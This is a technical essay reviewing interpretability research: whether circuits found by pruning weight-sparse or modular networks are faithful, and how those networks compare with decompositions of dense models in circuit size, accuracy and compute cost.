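$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Suppose the stream has four channels, and the first one favours the right answer. The full model might produce activations of 2, 6, 6 and 6. Their typical size is 5.29, and normalisation divides by this, so the first channel becomes 0.38. Suppose pruning then leaves only a quarter of the useful signal and removes nearly everything else, giving 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The typical size falls to 0.26, and the first channel becomes 1.89 after normalisation. The circuit has lost three-quarters of the useful signal but favours the right answer five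 times as strongly.

Drori found that activations just before the last normalisation were smaller in the pruned models. A circuit can therefore leave out most of the nodes that favour the right answer, because normalisation compensates for their absence. The same effect could restore a signal weakened by evenly spread attention.

To prevent this, Drori recorded the full model's divisors and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the first channel would then be 0.5/5.29, or about 0.09, and the circuit would need more nodes to restore the signal. Circuits did become much larger at the same loss. They handled names of the same gender better in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in one with 1,024. This surprised Drori, who suggests that luck in choosing the pruning settings may have played a part, because all 100 runs for each model shared them. Reusing the full model's divisors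 seems right in principle, but it doesn't solve the whole problem.

### Whether the fault lies with the pruning

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and considers the results little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. A weight-sparse model might compute in a simple way that a better pruning algorithm would find. The results also don't show that any particular circuit published by Gao and colleagues is wrong. They predicted from one circuit that long nested lists would cause mistakes, and the unpruned model did make those mistakes. A circuit found by chance would be unlikely to lead to a correct prediction.

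The two studies also remove nodes differently. Gao and colleagues fixed each removed node at its average activation, while Drori set it to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post, apparently from the team behind the original method, was surprised and said averages had generally given smaller circuits in their experiments.

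Whether a component is set to zero or fixed at its average can reverse a conclusion about what it does. Suppose a node's activation stays between 9 and 11, and later parts of the model depend on its being about 10. Fixing it at 10 removes only the variation, but setting it to zero also removes the constant they depend on. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports a case in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Setting one attention head to zero reduced a feature's activity by 57%, which made the head look like the feature's main source. Fixing the head at its average instead raised the feature's activity by 7%. This was one layer of one model, but *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reported in 2024 that scores for three well-known circuits depended heavily on such details.

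Another commenter objected to the argument from random networks by pointing out that a screw's shape can still be evidence of its purpose, even though anyone who searches through enough odd pieces of metal will find a usable screw. This is a fair point about circuits in general, since a trained model probably contains many parts that do what they appear to do. But it doesn't help a researcher tell those parts from ones that only look useful because the search selected them, and the nonsense circuit shows that the search can produce such parts.

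### Removing nodes in the worst combination

The most constructive reply came from a member of the group that develops parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a trained model's weights into simpler parts. The group had seen the same problem in its own work. The commenter wrote that a search in a large model can get almost any result with a small circuit by removing important nodes whose effects cancel.

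Suppose a model's score for the right answer is

$$\text{score} = c + a - b$$

where $c = 2$ comes from the circuit, and $a$ and $b$ are both 5 and come from nodes outside it. The full score is 2. Removing $a$ and $b$ together also leaves 2, so the circuit looks complete. But removing only $a$ gives −3. The model was depending on these two nodes to balance each other, and a description that omits both has left out part of how it works.

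The commenter therefore proposed giving an adversary control over the nodes outside the circuit. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an optimisation procedure then searches for the combination of other nodes whose removal increases the loss most. If the circuit is sufficient, no combination should increase the loss much. The adversary has to use the same combination for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could exploit random noise in each example and increase the loss a lot even when the circuit is faithful.

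In May 2026, members of this group applied the idea in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), which splits the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. For each input, it must be possible to remove the pieces that don't matter, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. Testing every combination is impossible, so the method tries some at random and uses optimisation to search for those that change the output most.

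When the researchers then diagrammed how pieces of this model interact, the adversarial search seemed important for identifying which pieces mattered. Bushnaq and colleagues say this casts some doubt on circuits from most other methods, including those that test only random removals or look for the largest set that can be removed at once. Their model was dense, so this doesn't show how many weight-sparse circuits would fail the same test, but it suggests Drori's findings aren't limited to sparse models.

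### The right answer by the wrong route

Olah's toy model shows that pressure for a simple explanation can, even without pruning, produce an explanation with a part the network doesn't have. The toy model concerns transcoders, simplified replacements for a layer of a trained network. A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input, using as few active features as possible.

The original layer in the toy model replaces each input with its absolute value, which takes two ReLUs:

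$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When the training inputs were random, the transcoder found this solution. Olah then made one input appear repeatedly. It was 1 in the first three positions and 0 in all the others, written $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$. With $p$ making up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised $p$ and produced the correct output for it:

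$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original layer has nothing like this, since it treats every position separately. The transcoder learned it because it was trained to use few features. Handling $p$ correctly takes three active features, one for each position, while memorising it takes one.

For example, suppose that $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$, and only the memorised feature is active near $p$. At $p$, $p \cdot x$ is 3 and the feature produces $(1, 1, 1)$, which is correct. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original layer's output becomes $(0.9, 1, 1)$. In the transcoder, $p \cdot x$ falls to 2.9 and the output becomes $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. The explanation gives the right answer at $p$ but wrongly implies that the second and third outputs depend on the first input.

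Olah's proposed remedy is to compare these sensitivities directly. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three positions, the tables at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Penalising the difference between the tables during training removed the memorised feature, but some remaining features were still slightly off. Olah presents the work as preliminary and notes that a transcoder might match the table using features that are barely active. He also notes that superposition in a real model may blur the table so much that matching it exactly would be undesirable.

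Imposed structure has an advantage here, because an explanation of a weight-sparse model can use the model's own units and weights, whereas a transcoder adds new parts that can differ from the originals. Pruning gives up some of this advantage, because a unit cut off from most of its inputs may no longer compute what it did before. Olah's memorised feature and the nodes that changed roles in Drori's circuits both come from a search that rewards small explanations.

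### Checks for a tidy circuit

These failures suggest a set of checks for any circuit that looks clear enough to believe.

| Check | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Reorder the units and delete the faintest connections | Structure that exists only in the drawing |
| Compare each node's activations in the circuit and the full model | Nodes that change roles after pruning |
| Use the full model's normalisation divisors | Weak signals made strong by pruning |
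| Remove the other nodes in many combinations, including the worst that a search can find | Missing parts whose effects cancel |
| Compare the circuit with the full model on new kinds of input | A rule that the full model doesn't use |
| Repeat the pruning from different random starts | A circuit that depends on luck |
| Prune for a nonsense task or in an untrained network | A search that can find almost anything |

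The comparison on new inputs should include the full model's mistakes, and it works better if researchers actively look for disagreements. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits from ordinary dense models differed most from their full models. Two of the three failed to behave like the full model, even though other researchers had studied all three closely.

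Researchers also need to check that the tests themselves work, and they can do so by trying them on networks whose workings are already known, as Jonas and Kording recommended. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to circuits that had been built into networks and to circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models. The built-in circuits did well. The discovered ones met only some of the requirements, and the best passed two of the three strictest tests, but they still differed greatly from random parts of the network. An imperfect circuit can therefore still capture a good deal of how a network works.

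A check can also be too strict. Drori ranked the nodes by how much the loss rose when each was removed from the full model, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere, and Drori suspected they only kept activations in their normal range, much as a constant bias would. Leaving such nodes out of an explanation may be reasonable, as long as the researcher says so and shows that a constant can replace them.

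Most of these checks are likely to make circuits larger, as fixing the normalisation divisors did. Drori recommends developing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then comparing sparse and dense models again. Gao and colleagues reported a sixteenfold difference in size between the smallest circuits their algorithm could find in the two kinds of model. The mechanisms the models actually use may differ in size by more or less than that.

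## Compared with what? Sparsity alone, ordinary networks and the cost

Most of the favourable results so far come from comparing a structured network with an ordinary one. When the structured network is easier to read, the reason may be sparsity rather than modularity, because the penalties that produce modules also remove most of a network's connections. The ordinary network might also look simpler if researchers analysed it with better tools. And the structured network may predict less accurately or take far more computing power to train.

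### Five ways to train a digit classifier

Nainani tried to separate these effects by training the same kind of digit classifier in five ways. One network had no penalty, one had only an L1 penalty, and one had full BIMT. The other two combined the L1 penalty with either BIMT's distance term or its swaps.

He then searched each network for two circuits, one that detects circles and one that detects straight lines. To find the circle circuit, he used activation patching. He copied one unit's activation at a time from a run on an 8 into a run on a 3, which looks like an 8 with open loops. The circuit consisted of the units in each layer whose copied activations moved the output furthest towards the output for the 8. For the straight-line circuit, he used pairs such as 4 and 9.

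A circuit's error is the average distance between its scores for the ten digits and the full network's scores. The ranges below are 95% intervals.

| Training method | Error, circles | Connections left, circles | Error, lines | Connections left, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (dense) | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 13.7% | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 4.5% | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.4% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 3.7% | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 4.2% |
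| L1 and distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.8% | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.9% |
| Full BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.4% | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.6% |

Most of the drop in error comes from sparsity. The L1 penalty alone accounts for 86% of the improvement from the dense network to BIMT on circles and 99% on lines. The rest of the improvement on circles is too large to attribute to uncertainty in the estimates, but on lines the intervals for L1 and BIMT almost coincide. Even on circles, the practical difference is small. BIMT's circuit distinguished 3s from 8s with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for the L1 circuit.

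Locality seems to matter more for circuit size. The L1 penalty cut the share of connections left in the circuit to about a third of the dense network's, and full BIMT cut it to about a third of that. Nearly all of the second reduction came from the distance term rather than the swaps.

But some of that reduction may come from sparsity rather than locality. The distance term lengthens every connection that isn't vertical, which strengthens the overall penalty. With units on a line of width 2 and layers 0.5 apart, two units at random positions are on average about 1.17 apart. Setting the width to zero, which is how Liu and colleagues remove locality, reduces every length to 0.5. Unless the researcher raises the penalty's strength to compensate, a typical weight in the L1 network is penalized less than half as much. Nainani used the default settings and doesn't describe raising the penalty.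 A fairer test would strengthen the L1 penalty until both networks had equally few connections.

The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because Nainani trained only one network per method and got the intervals by resampling the images 50 times. Changing the starting weights by one part in a million can alter the wiring that BIMT produces, so a second set of networks might give a different ranking. The error also isn't scaled to the size of each network's outputs, so part of the dense network's high error could reflect larger outputs.

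He also reports that modular training speeds up the search for circuits. The search for the circle circuit took 93.8 seconds in the BIMT network and 95.4 in the dense one, a difference of 1.7%. But the networks have the same number of units and the search tests each one, so it isn't clear why the times should differ. In a separate timing, the BIMT network took 1.7% longer than the L1 network to classify the same images. Differences this small may be measurement noise.

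### Shuffling the weights

If sparse training produced modules by itself, a separate penalty for modularity would be unnecessary. Filan and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing trained networks with shuffled copies. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on small images, removed 90% of the weights, and divided each network into 12 groups of units. Then they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and divided the shuffled networks in the same way. Shuffling keeps the number and sizes of the weights, so any difference between the trained and shuffled networks must come from how the weights are arranged.

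Dividing the normalised cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's weight that connects it to other groups. A lower share means a more modular network. These are the results for handwritten digits.

| Network after pruning | Weight leaving its group | Same, after shuffling | Networks more modular than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
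| L1 penalty | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
| Modular starting weights | 48% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, no penalty | 87% | 84% | 0 of 5 |

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the networks more modular, as did the pruning. The effect was consistent but small. Even in the dropout networks, 70% of a typical group's weight went to other groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, described such networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

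The networks trained with an L1 penalty were far less modular than random arrangements of their own weights. The gap is probably partly an artefact, because an L1 penalty leaves few sizeable weights, and scattering them at random may break the network into small disconnected pieces, which the measure scores as highly modular. But even without that comparison, a high share of the trained networks' weight was between groups, so an L1 penalty doesn't guarantee modules. Liu and colleagues likewise got a sparse but non-modular network when they trained without the distance term.

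Pruning could make a network more modular by removing connections between groups of neurons, or by leaving behind weights whose sizes happen to favour groups. To separate these effects, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the nonzero weights, which preserves the pattern of connections. The resulting networks were more modular than networks with all their weights shuffled but less modular than the trained ones, so both the pattern of connections and the sizes of the weights contribute to modularity.

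The modularity also seems to depend on learning. Networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels could not memorise the labels and ended up no more modular than their shuffles. Ten networks trained on only 3,000 random images, without dropout, all memorised the labels and were all more modular than their shuffles.

But the result varies with the type of network. Small pruned convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were no more modular than their shuffled versions. A larger one was reliably more modular only when trained with dropout. Six large image classifiers, trained by other groups without this pruning, were each more modular than nearly all of their shuffled versions, though sometimes by a tiny margin. In ResNet-50, 34.4% of the weight left its group, compared with 34.9% after shuffling.

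Sparse training sometimes produces a little modularity, but strong modularity requires a penalty or a modular starting point. Nainani's results suggest that sparsity alone accounts for most of the improvement in circuit error. If both findings hold in larger networks, researchers could get much of the benefit without modules.

### The case for looking after training

Many researchers would object to imposing any structure at all. A network may already have a simple organisation that isn't visible in its individual neurons. For example, suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the weights

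$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every input connects to every output, so a wiring diagram shows no modules. But the layer is the sum of two simple parts, one that responds only to the sum of the inputs and one that responds only to their difference. A penalty on connections between neurons would push the network away from this solution, even though it is already easy to understand in terms of those two parts.

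On this view, neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers should look for better ones after training. This approach has large practical advantages. It works on models people already use, it doesn't make them less accurate, and better tools can improve the explanation without retraining the model. By contrast, an explanation of a specially trained network might describe a mechanism that ordinary networks don't use.

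The best evidence comes from addition on a clock, one of the tasks that Liu and colleagues used to demonstrate BIMT. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained how a small transformer that they had not trained to be modular adds on a clock with 113 hours.

The transformer turns addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full circle plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The network does this at a few different speeds, or frequencies. For frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The network first represents the number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. It then combines them according to standard identities such as

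$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

From these it builds the sum of cosines described earlier, which is highest at the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked each part of this account. The activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. The weights leading to the outputs consisted almost entirely of waves at five frequencies, and most neurons were close to a simple combination of waves at a single frequency. When the researchers then ablated frequencies instead of neurons, removing any one of the five from the output made the model worse, while removing the rest did no harm.

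On this task, then, BIMT made the parts easier to see, but imposed structure was not necessary for understanding them.

The example's weakness is that mathematicians already had suitable units. Breaking a signal into waves is a standard technique, and it fits a task based on a circle. Nobody has a comparable list of units for grammar or writing code, so the rival approach needs methods for discovering them.

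### Splitting a dense model's weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition tries to discover the parts automatically by writing a network's weights as a sum of components, as in the two-part matrix above. Few components should matter for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced an earlier method that needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. It uses the simplest kind of component, which reads one combination of inputs and writes one combination of outputs. To find which components matter, it removes others at random and checks whether the output changes.

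*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* added the adversarial ablation described earlier and applied the approach to a small language model. Braun and colleagues emphasise that it can split up attention layers, which earlier methods have struggled with. A small follow-up, the hackathon project *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, suggests that the components are useful for more than drawing diagrams. Its author retrained selected components of the same model, and performance improved immediately when the author switched to a single component whose description mentioned only German.

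The method depends on components being inactive some of the time. Braun and colleagues acknowledge in a discussion of the work that if many circuits in one layer were active at every token of every prompt, the method could not easily distinguish them. For instance, if the inputs to the matrix above always had both a sum and a difference, neither part could be removed on any input, and nothing would show that they were separate.

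Another method from 2026 keeps the idea of sparse connections but introduces them after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$. This creates a middle layer of new units, each of which reads from some of the inputs and writes to some of the outputs. If $h$ is a typical list of inputs to the matrix, the method minimises

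$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$$

while limiting the total number of nonzero weights in $A$ and $B$. Researchers can then rank the new units by their importance for a task and ablate them, as they would with neurons.

In the most relevant experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, an ordinary language model from 2019. They compared the result with a model that had the same number of nonzero weights and was trained from scratch using Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse method.

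| Model | Nonzero weights | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed GPT-2 | 26.8 million | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Same, after adjusting its nonzero weights | 26.8 million | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Trained sparse from scratch | 26.8 million | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

The decomposed model predicted text as well as the sparse-trained model, using under 1% of the training text. On two of the four tasks, comparing numbers and choosing pronouns, its circuits were also about as small as the sparse-trained model's. On the other two, removing the circuit from the decomposed model lowered its performance. Removing it from the sparse-trained model barely affected the answers or slightly improved them, so that model may never have learned those two tasks well.

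This is a serious challenge to sparse training, but the comparison probably favours the decomposition. About 68% of the weights in both models were zero, compared with about 99.9% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also turned off the limit on how many activations could be nonzero. Their token count leaves out the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which is reasonable if the goal is to explain an existing model, but anyone deciding how to train a new one would need to count it.

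The same study supports the idea that sparse connections are useful, wherever they come from. Yan and colleagues also tried two exact ways of writing one of GPT-2's matrices as a product of two dense matrices. Circuits made from the units in these dense versions needed more connections than circuits from the sparse version, so finding new units isn't enough, and limiting their connections helps too.

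However, the decomposition is sparse only relative to the original matrix, which has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. In the main test on that matrix, the decomposition kept half as many weights as the original. If the middle layer had about 770 units, as in another of their experiments, each unit would have roughly 1,500 connections on average. That is too many for a person to read one by one, the way Gao and colleagues read the 9 connections in their string-closing circuit.

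Yan and colleagues list other limits. The decomposition isn't unique, so different settings may give different units. The circuits explain the replacement model, not the original, and the two may disagree on some inputs. The method worked on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but the researchers replaced only one of its matrices.

A better set of units may still leave too many connections to understand. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They translated its MLP layer into 4,096 more readable features, then calculated every direct connection among words, positions, features and outputs. They found about 331 million connections, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

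Many of these connections do nothing useful. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues suggest that such connections are a side effect of superposition. They could remove the least effective 70% with almost no loss of accuracy, and 85% with a modest loss. Removing 85% still leaves about 50 million of the 331 million connections in a one-layer model. When they removed 99%, which brought the count close to the original number of parameters, the model became much worse.

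Turner and colleagues think a different set of units might be sparser. Until someone finds one, the best argument for training models to be sparse from the start, as Gao and colleagues do, is that it avoids creating millions of misleading connections that would have to be discarded afterwards.

### The comparison that most studies leave out

Studies of structured networks seldom compare them with dense networks analysed in these ways. Nainani looked for circuits among the raw neurons of his dense network, as did Golechha and colleagues when they measured circuit size under their clusterability penalty, and Herbst and colleagues also probed raw neurons. Gao and colleagues, who report a sixteenfold difference in circuit size, likewise compared against the neurons and channels of a dense model.

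Such comparisons show only that neurons are a better set of units in structured networks than in dense ones. Supporters of the rival view would expect this, since they never claimed that a dense network's neurons were the right units. The dense network might need far fewer connections if researchers counted them between better units.

It's also possible that the advantage would survive. Gao and colleagues point out that earlier circuits made from learned features had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, but those circuits came from other models and tasks, so we can't compare the numbers directly. Yan and colleagues made the closest thing to a direct comparison and found rough equality on two tasks at moderate sparsity.

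### Accuracy and computing power

Small networks lose fairly little performance when structure is imposed on them. Liu and colleagues compared networks trained with and without BIMT. With BIMT, accuracy stayed at 100% on the two-moons task and both algebra tasks, and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits. Performance fell more on tasks that require precise numbers.

| Task | Squared error without BIMT | Squared error with BIMT |
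|---|---|---|
| Two separate formulas | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Sums of squares | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Applying a slope from one example | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |

The error in the distance formula rose about elevenfold. It is still small in absolute terms, since a squared error of 0.0013 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.036, but the increase might matter to a scientist who wanted an accurate formula. The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, which means a third more mistakes and might matter to anyone who needed to use it.

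Swapping units also makes training slower, and Nainani found that it needs almost one and a half times as much memory. Other methods can impose modularity with almost no loss of accuracy. In the table of shuffled networks above, those with modular starting weights reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for ordinary ones. Filan and colleagues set these weights by strengthening the connections within randomly chosen groups before training and weakening the others. When they used a penalty during training instead, along with pruning, accuracy on very small digit images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

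Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse language models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At that rate, if a dense model took one day to train, a comparable sparse model would take from about three months to almost three years on the same hardware.

AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. When a model's nonzero weights are scattered, a chip must either process whole blocks that are mostly zeros, doing the multiplications that sparsity should save, or use its slower general-purpose circuits, which on Nvidia's H100 chip have about one-sixteenth of the speed. Gao and colleagues found the general-purpose circuits faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

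Training also takes extra computation. The method has to calculate updates for all the weights, including those that are zero, to decide which to keep after each step. The model starts dense and stays partly dense for much of training. Many neurons stop working and waste computation.

Gao and colleagues expect to reduce some of these inefficiencies, but not to remove the main one. Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space for wiring, so it could not match the speed of a chip designed for dense blocks. They conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They hope instead to build a series of weight-sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look for mechanisms that larger models share.

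The main progress in 2026 on reducing the resources needed comes from avoiding sparse training. Yan and colleagues decomposed GPT-2 using about 1/140 as much text as they used to train a sparse model for comparison. Another version of their method uses only the weights and no text. It reproduces the weights more closely than the standard version, but the resulting model predicts text less well when most of the weights are removed.

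### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

If sparse models require too much compute to use, they might still help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues tested this with bridges, which translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a weight-sparse model trained alongside it. There is a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. One half maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and the other half maps them back.

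During training, the researchers run the first few layers of one model, translate the activations, and run the remaining layers of the other. They adjust the sparse model and the bridges to keep the final predictions close to the dense model's, as they should be if the translation is good. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP sublayers, so there are 256 ways to choose which model runs each one. The researchers train only on combinations that switch models once, and hope that the others work too.

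They then used the bridges to steer the dense model. In the sparse model, they picked a channel that seemed to carry a particular feature and calculated how much its activation would have to change for the feature to change. If the channel's activation is $a$ on the actual prompt and $a'$ on a prompt with the opposite feature, the change they made to the dense model's activations was

$$s\,(a' - a)\,v$$

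where $v$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to this channel and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1.

In the first test, the dense model had to close a string that began with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the model's activations as if the string had begun with a single quotation mark, and the probability that the model would close it with a single one rose steeply.

In the second test, the model had to continue a line of Python, with a colon after "while True" or a line break after "return True". One channel in the sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines that need a colon, such as those starting with "if" or "while". When the researchers gave the dense model a line with "return" and pushed its activations towards the pattern for "while", a colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

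These tests show that a direction found in a sparse model can carry the same information in a dense one, but not that the dense model computes that information in the same way. The researchers trained the bridges to translate between the models, so a bridge could find the right direction even if the models compute it differently. They also chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

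A stronger test would compare the steps the two models use. If the dense model closes strings in the same way as the sparse one, changing the translated signal for "a string opened here" should change where the dense model attends, but not which kind of quotation mark it stores. Gao and colleagues found that the two kinds of model predict largely the same tokens poorly. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models with different random starts. This makes shared mechanisms more plausible, though two models can also do badly on the same tokens because those tokens are hard to predict.

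Bridges don't remove the cost of sparse training, because someone still has to train a sparse model for each dense one. Gao and colleagues suggest saving money by training the sparse model only on text related to one important behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request.

### What a fair comparison would involve

A fair test would start with three language models trained on the same text. One would be dense, and the second would be weight-sparse, with its connections wherever training put them. The third would have as many nonzero weights as the second, but a penalty would keep most of them inside modules. All three should predict text equally well, and researchers should train each several times from different random starts. Comparing the second model with the third would show what modularity adds to sparsity, which Nainani's experiment could only suggest.

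Researchers would analyse every model using its raw neurons, a sparse decomposition and a parameter decomposition, and keep the best result for each model. They should include the structured models, since a decomposition might simplify them further. To prevent a small but misleading circuit from being chosen, each circuit would have to reproduce the original model's behaviour, even when everything outside the circuit is adversarially ablated. The researchers would also use each explanation to predict new mistakes, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted mistakes on long lists.

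Researchers comparing sparse and dense models would need to count the computing power used for both training and analysis. If a sparse model takes 100 times as much computing power to train as a dense one, the people analysing the dense model should be allowed to use the difference for better tools. If the two models then proved equally easy to interpret, the dense one would be preferable, because its owner could also use it for ordinary work. Sparse training would be worthwhile only if it led to explanations that the same amount of computing power could not extract from a dense model.
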